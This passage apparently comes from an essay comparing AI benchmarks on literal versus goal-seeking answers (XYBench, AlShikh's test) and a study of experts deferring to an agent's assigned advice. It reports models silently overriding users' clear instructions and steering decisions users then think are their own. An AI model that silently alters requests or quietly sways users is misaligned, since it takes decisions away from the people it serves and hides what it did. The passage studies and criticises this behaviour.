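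XYBench gives its highest marks to the kind of reply that AlShikh's standard rules out. This matters less for XYBench than it would for finished documents, because most of its questions ask for advice. Someone who asks how to extract data from a file with a text pattern, and gets instructions for a dedicated tool instead, can see that the answer has changed. But training a model only to maximize XYBench scores could teach it to drop the user's chosen approach without comment. If a developer instead trained only against these silent overrides, the model could learn to follow every request literally.

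The choice of questions has the same effect. XYBench excludes questions for which a direct answer is enough, so a model that always looks for a goal beyond the literal request is rarely penalized. AlShikh used only clear and lawful instructions, which favors a model that always takes requests literally. Users send both kinds of request, and the model has to tell them apart. Of the tests described here, only Sikes and Sreedharan's penalizes both errors, because an answer fails if it misses one of the person's goals or adds one the person doesn't have.

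The two errors need not trade off exactly. On XYBench's Stack Overflow questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a solution to the underlying goal 59 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the five models, while newer Claude models had the highest rates of silent override in AlShikh's test. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different models, but models from the same family can apparently leave a mistaken approach unquestioned in one setting and alter a clear instruction in another.

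### Advice that users follow too easily

Flagging a problem leaves the decision with the user only if users make it themselves. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyze data and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four points in the analysis and the final recommendation each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. The agent argued honestly for its option, and the participants didn't know that the option had been assigned.

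They went along with the agent on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, where 50 percent would have meant no influence. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

Both options in this experiment were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. People might resist more when the advice conflicts with something they care about, as it would for a gardener with boxes of fresh soil. But the participants were experts working in their own field, and a user who knows less than the model is even less equipped to resist its advice. A warning under the neighbor's note is much better than a silent change, because the gardener can see it and ignore it. Many users will probably follow the warning, though, so the model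 still needs to guess their goal well.
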